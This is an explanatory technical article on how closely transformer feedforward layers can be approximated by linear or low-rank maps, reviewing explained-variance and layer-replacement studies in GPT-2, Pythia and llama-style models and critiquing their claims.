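# Linear and low-rank analysis of transformer feedforward layers

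## What does a feedforward layer compute, and in what senses can it be linear or low-rank?

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward layer, which transforms each token's vector separately. Papers also call the feedforward layer the MLP or the FFN.

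Feedforward layers hold most of the weights in transformer blocks, and researchers have found them harder to explain than attention. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) mostly studied small transformers without feedforward layers, and called this a major weakness of their work. Much of the difficulty comes from a nonlinear function in the middle of the layer. Without it, the usual form of the layer would reduce to multiplication by a single matrix, which can be fully analyzed with linear algebra. Researchers have therefore studied how close a trained layer comes to that simple case, or whether it splits into simple pieces. "Linear" and "low-rank" have several meanings in this work, and a result under one meaning may not imply anything about the others.

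### The layer's two common forms

Elhage and colleagues call the running vector for each token the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream by applying a linear map to it and writes by adding its output back. The stream itself does no processing, so multiplying a layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix gives the direct connection between the two. Matrix multiplication alone cannot describe the path through a feedforward layer, because the layer contains a nonlinear function.

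*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, built the layer from two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. With vectors as columns, the formula is

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\, s(W_{\text{in}}x + b) + c.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ turns the input $x$ into a longer hidden vector, the function $s$ acts on each coordinate separately, and $W_{\text{out}}$ brings the result back to the original length. The vectors $b$ and $c$ are constant offsets. A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden vector after $s$ has acted on it. The 2017 design used the ReLU function, $s(z)=\max(0,z)$. GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, uses GELU, $s(z)=z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. GELU is a smoothed ReLU that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and sends large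 negative values almost to zero.

In GPT-2, the input $x$ is the residual stream after layer normalisation (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). Normalisation subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its spread, which makes it nonlinear. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out that holding the spread constant turns normalisation into a linear map with an offset. The formula above starts after normalisation, so finding that the feedforward layer is nearly linear does not imply that the whole path from residual stream to output is linear.

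GPT-2 small, the model in many of these studies, has 12 blocks. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) lists the model's residual stream as having 768 dimensions and its hidden vector as having 3,072. Each feedforward layer therefore has $2 \times 768 \times 3{,}072 = 4{,}718{,}592$ weights, excluding the offsets. With a stream of $d$ dimensions and the usual fourfold expansion, a feedforward layer has $8d^2$ weights and an attention layer has $4d^2$, which is why feedforward layers are often said to hold two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. That fraction excludes the table of token vectors, which makes up a large share of a small model. The twelve feedforward layers of GPT-2 small hold about 57 million of its 124 million parameters, a little under half.

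Most recent open models use a gated form instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed several versions, of which the SwiGLU layer has become the most common:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Here each neuron is the product of two weighted sums of the input's coordinates, one of which has first passed through SiLU, a function shaped much like GELU. The third matrix adds weights, so Shazeer cut the hidden width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048 in a model with a 768-dimensional stream, which kept the total at 4,718,592 weights.

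Shazeer trained these variants inside T5, an encoder-decoder model, to fill in missing spans of web text. After 524,288 training steps, the held-out log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) was 1.677 for ReLU and 1.636 for SwiGLU. The bilinear layer $W_{\text{down}}(W_{\text{gate}}x\odot W_{\text{up}}x)$, which has no activation function, reached 1.648, so the product alone accounted for most of the gain in that experiment. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain. Lyu, Xu and colleagues argue in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (ICML 2026) that gating mainly speeds up optimisation. Their theory covers two-layer networks in a simplified training regime.

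### What the nonlinear function adds

Delete $s$ from the ungated layer and the two matrices merge:

$$W_{\text{out}}(W_{\text{in}}x+b)+c = (W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}})x + (W_{\text{out}}b+c).$$

Without the activation function, the two weight matrices in a GPT-2 small feedforward layer could be replaced by their product $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$, a 768 by 768 matrix with 589,824 entries, an eighth as many as the original two combined. The expansion to 3,072 dimensions would then add nothing to what the layer can compute. Removing SiLU from the gated layer leaves the bilinear layer, which is still not linear because its output quadruples when the input doubles.

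The function $s$ also makes individual neurons natural candidates for meaningful units, though it doesn't guarantee that they are meaningful. Ferrando and colleagues explain that in a purely linear network, one can rotate the hidden vector by any orthogonal matrix and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the output, so no set of hidden coordinates is better than another. Because $s$ acts on each coordinate separately, the same rotation would generally change the output.

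One can write the ungated layer neuron by neuron. Let $w_i$ be row $i$ of $W_{\text{in}}$, taken as a vector, and $v_i$ column $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$. Then

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_{i} s(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\,v_i + c.$$

Neuron $i$ takes the dot product of the input with $w_i$, applies the activation function $s$, and adds $v_i$, scaled by the result, to the residual stream. In a gated layer, each neuron takes dot products of the input with two vectors but still writes along only one direction.

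In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) gave an influential interpretation of this sum, treating each $w_i$ as a key that detects a pattern in the text and each $v_i$ as a value, a stored suggestion about the next token. The transformer's inventors had already made this comparison in 2017, according to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022). Geva and colleagues tested it on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For 160 randomly chosen neurons, graduate students looked at the 25 text fragments that activated each one most strongly. They found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and 65 to 80 per cent of the fragments fitted some pattern.

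The evidence about values was weaker. Up to layer 10, a value's top-ranked token almost never matched the token that followed the neuron's strongest fragment. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5 per cent, which is far above chance (0.0004 per cent) but still low. Because the analysis covered only each neuron's 25 strongest fragments, it also doesn't show what a neuron does at ordinary activation levels. Other results in the same paper show that a layer does not behave like a lookup table with one entry per fact. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it.

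Researchers still disagree about how to interpret feedforward layers. *Darkness Visible* (2026), a preprint about the last feedforward layer of GPT-2 small, concludes that this layer determines whether to intervene and does not retrieve knowledge. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defends the neurons as units of analysis.

### Rank and the singular value decomposition

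The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can write to. A rank-one matrix reads one direction and writes one direction. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and the singular value decomposition (SVD) is a particular way of choosing them: the input directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. Each pair of directions has a singular value, the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector along that input direction. A two-by-two example has whole numbers throughout:

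$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\3&-5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\4&-4\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first piece depends on the difference between the two inputs, and its output lies along the direction $(1,2)$, with a singular value of about 6.3. The second depends on their sum, and its output lies along $(2,-1)$, with a singular value of about 3.2. Keeping only the first piece gives the best rank-one approximation, meaning the one with the smallest total squared error over the matrix entries. It retains 80 per cent of the sum of the squared entries (40 out of 50). The same method works for larger matrices, and Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* that truncating the SVD solves the low-rank approximation problem.

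The example also shows that a low-rank approximation can be good for the weights but useless for the data. Suppose the inputs that actually occur have nearly equal coordinates, such as $(1,1)$. The full matrix sends $(1,1)$ to $(4,-2)$, while the best rank-one approximation from the SVD sends it to zero. For this reason, some researchers fit low-rank maps to recorded inputs and outputs instead of to the weights.

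The other difficulty is that rank-one pieces are not unique. The same matrix is also

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-5\end{pmatrix},$$

where one piece responds only to the first input and the other only to the second. If a model had learned two separate rules, "the first input produces $(4,3)$" and "the second input produces $(0,-5)$", this second split would recover them. The SVD would return two mixtures, because the output directions $(4,3)$ and $(0,-5)$ are not perpendicular.

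In a trained model, low rank can only be approximate. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports that both feedforward matrices in all 12 layers of GPT-2 small have full rank, which is 768 for matrices of this shape. Every direction of the residual stream therefore has some effect, however small.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents and uses, such as the text being Python code. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* stresses that the word normally refers to a property the model does represent, not one it could represent in theory. The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that features correspond to directions in the model's vectors, and that the length along a direction gives the feature's strength. The hypothesis concerns the vectors that pass between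 layers, so a layer can be strongly nonlinear and still have linearly represented features in both its input and output.

Superposition means that a model stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not perpendicular. For example, a plane can hold three features along directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, a reading along either of the other directions gives −0.5 instead of 0. A ReLU removes such negative readings, and such errors stay tolerable as long as few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues suspected something like superposition because, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and all of those neurons write into that stream. If superposition is common, perpendicular singular vectors cannot line up with all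 the features at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to undo superposition. It learns a long list of directions $d_j$ and rewrites each vector as $x\approx\sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j$, with nearly all the strengths $a_j(x)$ equal to zero. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) calls the result a sparse, overcomplete basis, where "overcomplete" means that there are more directions than dimensions. A transcoder applies the same idea to a layer's operation by learning to predict the feedforward layer's output from its input, using a few active units at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

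### Four claims about linearity

In the simplest sense, a feedforward layer is linear if one linear map plus a constant offset approximates its output for all inputs, so that $\mathrm{FF}(x)\approx Ax+a$. Whether this holds depends on the layer and the text, because a function that is strongly nonlinear elsewhere may be nearly linear over the region where the inputs fall. In the preprint *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) measured how much of the output's variance the best such map explains. In GPT-2 small, this ranged from 22 per cent in one layer to 99.6 per cent in another.

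A much weaker claim allows a different linear map for each input. ReLU, GELU and SiLU all have the form $s(z)=z\,g(z)$, so for the ungated layer

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=W_{\text{out}}\,G(x)\,(W_{\text{in}}x+b)+c,$$

where $G(x)$ is a diagonal matrix of the factors $g$. This is an identity. It holds for any such layer with any weights, trained or random, and so the existence of the map is no discovery. Its content may be.

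Holding $G$ at its value for one input gives the frozen-gate map, which reproduces the layer's output at that input. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives, gives the layer's response to small changes in that input. The two matrices are the same for ReLU but differ in general. For example, for the one-dimensional bilinear layer $f(x)=x\cdot x$ at $x=3$, the frozen-gate map multiplies by 3 and returns the correct output, 9, while the derivative is 6.

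Between these two lies the claim that the layer is a set of small linear maps that switch on and off. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary report from Anthropic, write it as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)\approx\sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x-b_t)\,U_tV_t\,x.$$

The factor $\phi(\cdot)$ determines whether map $t$ is on and how strongly, and $U_tV_t$ is a matrix of limited rank. This adds to the previous claim the requirement that the same limited set of maps be reused across all inputs, with only a few on at a time. The maps don't have to be low-rank, and *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) proposes a similar design in which every map has full rank.

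Finally, the weight matrices may be approximately low-rank, $W_{\text{in}}\approx\sum_r p_r q_r^{\top}$, with the nonlinear function left in place. Low-rank weights take less storage, but the layer can still be strongly nonlinear, even when the weights have rank one. Conversely, a layer that computes exactly $x\mapsto x$ is linear but has full rank.

The four senses give different results for a layer that takes absolute values, which Olah (2025) uses for another purpose in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. Each output is $|x_i|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$, so 768 inputs need 1,536 neurons. If the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, the best single linear map explains none of the variance. If they are all positive, the identity matrix is exact. At any one input with no zero coordinates, the diagonal matrix of the inputs' signs is an exact linear map,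 and it has rank 768. The layer is also a sum of 1,536 rank-one maps, each switched on or off by its ReLU, and half of them are on at any such input. Both weight matrices have rank 768 and equal singular values, so neither has a good low-rank approximation. The product $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$ is zero, even when the inputs are all positive and the best linear map is the identity, so multiplying a layer's two matrices does not generally give its best linear approximation.

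### Three standards for a good approximation

Output faithfulness is how closely an approximation's outputs match the layer's outputs. Researchers measure it by computing explained variance on held-out text, or by replacing the layer with the approximation and recording how much the model's perplexity rises. Both tests use the kind of inputs the model ordinarily receives.

Mechanistic faithfulness also requires the approximation to respond to changes in the input as the layer does. Olah trained transcoders to imitate the absolute-value layer and repeated one special input, with 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, in about 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder developed a single unit that recognised this input and produced all three nonzero outputs. The result was correct, but the original layer has no such mechanism. If the second coordinate falls from 1 to 0.9, the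 true layer's first output stays at 1, while the transcoder's changes because the same unit produces all three outputs. Comparing Jacobians exposes the difference, and when Olah penalised mismatched Jacobians during training, the memorising unit disappeared. The note is informal, and Olah asks readers to place low confidence in it, but the example is enough to show that a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output through a different mechanism.

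A related failure can occur across layers when transcoders write to several later layers at once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) shows, in a toy model whose true circuit is known, that these transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same behaviour.

Mechanistic faithfulness does not establish the strongest claim, that the pieces of an approximation are the model's own features. The two ways of splitting the small matrix above give different pieces, but both sum to the same matrix, so they agree on every output and on every response to a changed input. Tests of only this map's inputs and outputs therefore cannot distinguish them. Evidence for one split has to come from elsewhere in the model, for instance from which directions earlier layers write and later layers read, or from the effect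 of removing one piece and leaving the other. Researchers disagree about how often the pieces found so far would pass such tests.

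## How much of a feedforward layer can one linear map reproduce?

The simplest of these claims, that one map $Ax+a$ serves for every input, is also the easiest to test. Run text through a model, record each input $x$ to one feedforward layer together with its output $\mathrm{FF}(x)$, and look for the matrix $A$ and offset $a$ that make the average squared error $E\,\|\mathrm{FF}(x)-Ax-a\|^2$ as small as possible. This is ordinary linear regression with several hundred outputs instead of one, and it has an exact solution:

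$$A=\mathrm{Cov}[\mathrm{FF}(x),x]\;\mathrm{Cov}[x]^{-1},\qquad a=E[\mathrm{FF}(x)]-A\,E[x].$$

The map then explains the following share of the layer's output variance:

$$R^2=1-\frac{E\,\|\mathrm{FF}(x)-Ax-a\|^2}{E\,\|\mathrm{FF}(x)-E[\mathrm{FF}(x)]\|^2}.$$

Whipp computes this share on held-out text and calls it linear recoverability. It equals 1 for an exact map and 0 for a map that does no better than always returning the layer's average output. The measure sums errors over all output coordinates, so coordinates with larger variance count for more. Some of the most striking results below depend on this weighting.

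### The average Jacobian

If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, one can write down the best map directly from the weights. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, did this with Stein's lemma. In one dimension the lemma is a short calculation: the standard normal density satisfies $\varphi'(z)=-z\varphi(z)$, so integration by parts turns $E[z\,h(z)]$ into $E[h'(z)]$. In many dimensions it gives $\mathrm{Cov}[\mathrm{FF}(x),x]=E[J(x)]\,\mathrm{Cov}[x]$, where $J(x)$ is the layer's Jacobian at $x$. Put this into the regression formula and the input covariance cancels:

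$$A=E[J(x)]=W_{\text{out}}\;\mathrm{diag}\big(E[s'(W_{\text{in}}x+b)]\big)\;W_{\text{in}}.$$

The best linear map is thus the product $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$ with each neuron weighted by the average slope of the activation function over that neuron's inputs. For ReLU, the slope is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so the weight is the fraction of inputs that turn the neuron on. This is why the best map for the absolute-value layer depends on the inputs. Symmetric inputs make all the weights ½, which gives the zero matrix, while inputs that are nearly always positive make half the weights close to 1 and the rest close to 0, which gives almost exactly the identity.

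A single ReLU neuron shows how good such a fit can be. Let its preactivation $z=w\cdot x+b$ be Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance 1. The best line has slope $\Phi(m)$, the probability that the neuron is on, and so it accounts for a variance of $\Phi(m)^2$. The neuron's full variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}[\mathrm{ReLU}(z)]=(m^2+1)\,\Phi(m)+m\,\varphi(m)-\big(m\,\Phi(m)+\varphi(m)\big)^2.$$

At $m=0$ the best line explains 0.25 of the neuron's variance of 0.341, or about 73 per cent. At $m=-2$ the neuron is on for only 2.3 per cent of inputs, and the best line is almost flat and explains about 9 per cent. At $m=2$ it explains 99.5 per cent. A line therefore fits neurons that are nearly always on much better than neurons that are rarely on, although the neuron at $m=-2$ has only about a sixtieth of the variance of the one at $m=0$.

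Averaging these shares does not give the share for the whole layer, because the linear parts of different neurons can cancel. With $z$ centred at zero, a line explains 73 per cent of the variance of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and the same share for $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. It explains none of the variance of their sum, $|z|, and all of the variance of their difference, $z$.

Real activations are not Gaussian, and the average-Jacobian formula can then give a very poor linear fit. Suppose a preactivation is $-2$ for a fifth of inputs and $0.5$ for the rest, which again gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The neuron's average slope is 0.8, but it outputs only 0 or 0.5, and a line with slope 0.2 fits both cases exactly. Belrose and Rigg tested their formulas on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and they say it is unclear whether the derivation extends usefully to other input distributions.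 The studies of language models below therefore fit the map to recorded activations.

### Explained variance, layer by layer

In an early measurement of this kind, Mickus, Paperno and Constant (*How to Dissect a Muppet*, 2022) fitted a linear regression to each feedforward layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They used almost 900,000 tokens of European Parliament proceedings. The regressions left 30 to 60 per cent of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer.

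Whipp's preprint of June 2026 covers 36 layers in three small models, each with 12 blocks and a 768-dimensional stream: GPT-2 small, Pythia-160m (from a family of research models trained by EleutherAI) and llama-160m, which has gated SwiGLU layers. The depth survey used about 15,000 tokens of Wikipedia text per layer and held out a fifth of them for scoring. Counting layers from 0, it gave these values of $R^2$:

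| Layer | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

How linearity changes with depth varies between models. GPT-2 small is most linear near the start and least linear in the middle, while in Pythia-160m linearity dips in layer 1 and then rises fairly steadily. Neighbouring layers can differ by half the scale or more, as layers 3 and 4 of llama-160m do.

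GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m have the same width, depth and GELU activation, yet layer 1 scores 0.95 in one and 0.45 in the other. Whipp concludes that linear recoverability is learned rather than architectural. The comparison rules out size and activation function as explanations, but other architectural differences remain. Pythia's attention and feedforward layers work in parallel on the same stream, whereas GPT-2's feedforward layer comes after attention. The two models also encode token positions differently and were trained on different text. Training one architecture several times from different random seeds would test the conclusion more directly.

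The profiles changed little when Whipp repeated the survey on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles. For each model, the new profile correlated with the Wikipedia profile at 0.95 or higher. Layer scores changed by 0.03 to 0.07 on average and by about 0.20 at most. Individual values are less reliable than the overall shapes. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small scores 0.67 in the depth survey and 0.74 in Whipp's more detailed comparison of two layers, which used about 30,000 tokens. Whipp attributes this difference to sampling. In a five-fold cross-validation, where each fifth of the text serves once as the test set, the same layer averages only 0.43. This suggests that for some layers the choice of held-out passage matters more than the paper's general conclusion about stability implies. Layer 2, however, scores 0.996 in every fold.

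The near-perfect score for layer 2 comes mostly from a single direction of very large variance, which the linear map predicts accurately. The map predicts most individual output coordinates poorly, with a median score of only 0.16. Layer 0 of Pythia-160m has a lower total score, 0.92, but its median coordinate scores 0.89, so it is closer to linear across its coordinates than layer 2.

Training the linear map by gradient descent instead of solving for it exactly can make a nearly linear layer look strongly nonlinear if training stops too early. Gradient descent fits the large-variance input directions quickly and the small-variance ones extremely slowly, and in GPT-2 small the largest variance is about 30 million times the smallest. For layer 1, Whipp's trained map reached an $R^2$ of about 0.25 after 3,000 steps and needed around 50,000 steps to catch up with the exact solution's 0.95.

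Whipp also tried two layers of TinyLlama-1.1B, a SwiGLU model with a 2,048-dimensional stream, and found an $R^2$ of only 0.04 to 0.07. These scores are far lower than those of any of the small models, but error in the fit may explain part of the gap. The median output coordinate had a negative score on held-out text, −0.02 in the early layer and −0.21 in the deep one. The true best map can't score below zero, because a map that ignores the input already scores zero, so the negative scores point to fitting error. With 15,000 tokens, about 12,000 training rows have to determine 2,049 coefficients for every output coordinate, and noise in those coefficients alone could lower $R^2$ by around 0.2. Whipp treats the TinyLlama result as directional only, but it may not be reliable enough to show even the direction.

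### The cost of swapping the layer out

The other measure of output faithfulness is the rise in perplexity when the linear map replaces the layer. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error: a value of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, made such swaps in six models, one layer at a time. Like Whipp's study, this is a single-author preprint. Balogh fitted each map on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, with a very small penalty on large weights to keep the solution stable, and measured perplexity on other passages. The rises were as follows:

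| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest swap | Costliest swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (345M parameters) | 23 of 24 | layer 8, +1.6% | layer 23, +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 36 of 36 | layer 5, +0.38% | layer 31, +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | layer 5, +8.6% | layer 2, +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | layer 12, +3.1% | layer 6, +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | layer 6, +7.4% | layer 2, +31.7% |
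| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | layer 10, +1.9% | layer 0, +513.2% |

Replacing any single feedforward layer in GPT-2 Large with a matrix degrades the model by less than 4 per cent. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing one of layers 7 to 15 does about as little damage, but replacing layer 0 destroys the model. None of the middle layers tested in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B stays under 4 per cent, which contradicts Balogh's claim that every model has middle layers that do. Balogh sampled only five or six layers in each of the three smaller Pythia models, so replacing an untested layer might do more damage than the worst result reported. The table also omits layer 0 of GPT-2 Medium, although the paper's introduction describes replacing the first layer as catastrophic. Part of the degradation in the widest models may again be fitting error, since Pythia-2.8B has 2,560 input dimensions and Balogh used the same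 10,000 tokens throughout.

Both studies include Pythia-160m, so their results can be roughly compared. Replacing the feedforward layer with a linear map at layer 2 raises perplexity by 117.9 per cent in Balogh's results, or about 53 points, and by 56 points in Whipp's. At layer 0, the increase is 16.9 per cent in Balogh's results, or about 8 points, and 52 points in Whipp's. Balogh and Whipp evaluated on different passages and fitted on different amounts of text, so some disagreement was likely, but the sixfold gap at layer 0 suggests that the increase in perplexity at fragile layers depends heavily on such details.

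Balogh then asked whether the model could use the linear map for some tokens and the full layer for the rest. For each token position, Balogh computed how much the prediction error rose when the linear map replaced the layer, then trained a logistic regression on the layer's input to identify the positions where the rise was small. The regression acts as a gate and has one weight per input dimension plus an offset. In GPT-2 models, it sent 25 to 56 per cent of positions to the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1 per cent.

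The gate is only slightly better than chance at choosing where to replace the full layer. Given one position where the full layer is needed and one where it isn't, the gate ranks them correctly 54 to 61 per cent of the time. It still works because replacing the layer barely affects most positions. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median rise in error is 0.003, while the 95th percentile is 0.45. Choosing positions at random would also work fairly well. If replacing the layer everywhere makes the model 2 per cent worse, replacing it at a random 40 per cent of positions should make it roughly 0.8 per cent worse. Most of the saving therefore comes from how little the replacement harms the model, and the gate's choices add a little more.

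In Balogh's tests, neither a token's properties nor its identity reliably predicted how much the linear map hurt. Thirteen properties, including frequency and part of speech, explained at most 1.3 per cent of the variation. Balogh had first thought that the gate separated function words, such as "the" and "of", from content words. The gate's direction in activation space did correlate with that distinction, at between 0.18 and 0.62 depending on the layer, but the idea failed when Balogh checked it on individual tokens. Balogh also listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the full layer 12 in one sample of Wikipedia. Of the 149 that appeared often enough in a second sample, only 47 still seemed to need the full layer, and 40 did better with the linear map. The correlation between the two samples was 0.04, and with a collection of fiction it was slightly negative.

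This is good evidence that a fixed list of tokens is useless for deciding where to skip the nonlinear function, but weaker evidence for Balogh's further claim that the choice depends on context alone. Some entries on the list were averages over as few as ten occurrences of a quantity with a very long tail, and averages that noisy would correlate poorly between samples even if tokens did differ. Balogh's comparison of gates is also ambiguous. At layer 23, a gate given only the contextual part of the input scored 0.605, against 0.609 for the full gate and 0.567 for one given only the token's embedding. It also lists 0.607 for "token type", which is as good as the score for context, but Balogh doesn't define that category.

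In a follow-up, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) found a more regular pattern in the last layer of GPT-2 small, where seven neurons are on for most tokens and an eighth is on mainly when those seven are off. Removing the layer raised perplexity by 10.1 per cent on tokens where all seven were on, and by 43.3 per cent where their agreement broke down. The pattern disappears in an untrained copy of the model, so it isn't a by-product of GELU. Because the experiment removes the layer instead of linearising it, it shows where the layer matters most, which need not be where it is least linear.

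### Were some of the nonlinear layers harmful?

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* also makes the stronger claim that the nonlinear layers in the middle of GPT-2 Medium were "actively harmful". The evidence comes from runs in which Balogh replaced layers 10 to 13 with fixed linear maps and then trained the rest of the model on Wikipedia text. Where Balogh gives only the percentage for a run, the perplexity below is calculated from it.

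| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.98 | |
| Layers 10–13 linear, no further training | 27.09 | +17.9% |
| The same, after 2,000 training steps | 20.64 | −10.2% |
| The same, trained for longer | about 19.9 | −13.5% |
| Original layers kept, ordinary fine-tuning | about 19.6 | −14.8% |
| Gates mixing linear maps and original layers | 19.00 | −17.3% |

The 10.2 per cent gain is smaller than the gain from ordinary fine-tuning, which improved the model that kept all its nonlinear layers by 14.8 per cent. The linearised model gained less than that even with additional training. OpenAI left Wikipedia out of GPT-2's training data, so almost any training on Wikipedia text lowers perplexity on other Wikipedia text. Whipp found the same effect in GPT-2 small. Briefly training only the linear replacement for layer 1 brought perplexity 7 points below that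 of the untouched model, but giving the original layer the same training lowered it by 21 points.

Only the gated version beat ordinary fine-tuning. It had 2,000 steps of full training, then 3,000 more in which only the gates, with 262,000 parameters in total, could change. Balogh describes the fine-tuned control as having the same compute budget but doesn't give its number of steps. If the control stopped after 2,000 steps, the comparison is unequal. The gated model also has more parts than the control, because it contains both the linear maps and the original nonlinear layers.

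Even if the budgets were equal, the result would not show that the nonlinear layers were harmful. After training, the gates gave the nonlinear path an average weight of about 36 per cent. The purely linear version ended at about 19.9, and adding the nonlinear layers back lowered this to 19.0, whereas harmful layers should have raised it. A mixture of the two paths may work slightly better than the original layer on this text, but confirming this would take repeated runs with matched budgets. Balogh's other evidence is that gating a single layer sometimes beats the untouched model, but the improvements are at most 0.25 per cent and come from picking the best of several gate designs at each layer.

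### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Whipp calls the middle layers of GPT-2 small strongly nonlinear, while Balogh calls those of GPT-2 Medium nearly linear. The models differ, but the conclusions differ mainly because Whipp measures explained variance and Balogh measures how much worse a model performs when a linear map replaces a layer. Pythia-160m has higher explained variance than GPT-2 small in Whipp's table (0.79 against 0.57, averaged over layers), yet Balogh finds that linearising layers harms the Pythia family much more than GPT-2.

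Whipp's own swaps show that a linear map can explain most of a layer's variance and still raise perplexity sharply when it replaces the layer, while a map that explains almost none can raise it much less. In llama-160m, the map explains 96 per cent of the variance of layer 0, but using it raises perplexity by 76 points from a base of about 41. For layer 3, it explains 98 per cent, and perplexity rises by 40 points. In GPT-2 small, the map explains 79 per cent of the variance of layer 0, and perplexity rises by only 2.6 points. For the two TinyLlama layers, where the map explains almost nothing, perplexity rises by between 2.9 and 5.1 points from a base of 19.8.

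A linear map can have high explained variance and still make a serious error, because the measure weights each output coordinate by its variance. Suppose one coordinate carries 96 per cent of a layer's variance and later layers mostly use the others. A map that reproduces only that coordinate scores 0.96 but loses nearly everything the later layers use. The risk is especially high in early layers, because every later layer works on their output. In layer 0 of llama-160m, adding a small bilinear term to the linear map reduced the degradation from 76 points to 43, even though it raised explained variance by only 0.002.

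A small increase in perplexity when a linear map replaces a layer doesn't have to mean that the layer is nearly linear. The model may simply not depend much on that layer. The clearest example is TinyLlama, which still performed fairly well with a map that explains 5 per cent of the variance and is therefore close to a constant. As Balogh acknowledges, a layer adds its output to the residual stream, so if the output is small relative to the stream, even a poor approximation changes little. But Balogh also writes that the linear map captures more than 96 per cent of a middle layer's effect, a figure that seems to come from perplexity increases of under 4 per cent. To infer this, we would also need the increase from replacing the same layer with its average output. If that increase is 5 per cent and the linear map's is 4 per cent, the map has captured a fifth of the effect.

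### Whole blocks and larger models

Before these two studies, the best-known claim about linearity in transformers concerned the residual stream rather than feedforward layers. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) compared the residual stream after one block with the stream after the next, in models that included GPT, OPT, BLOOM and Llama. They centred both sets of vectors, scaled each to the same total size, and found that the best linear map from one to the other explained about 99 per cent of the variance.

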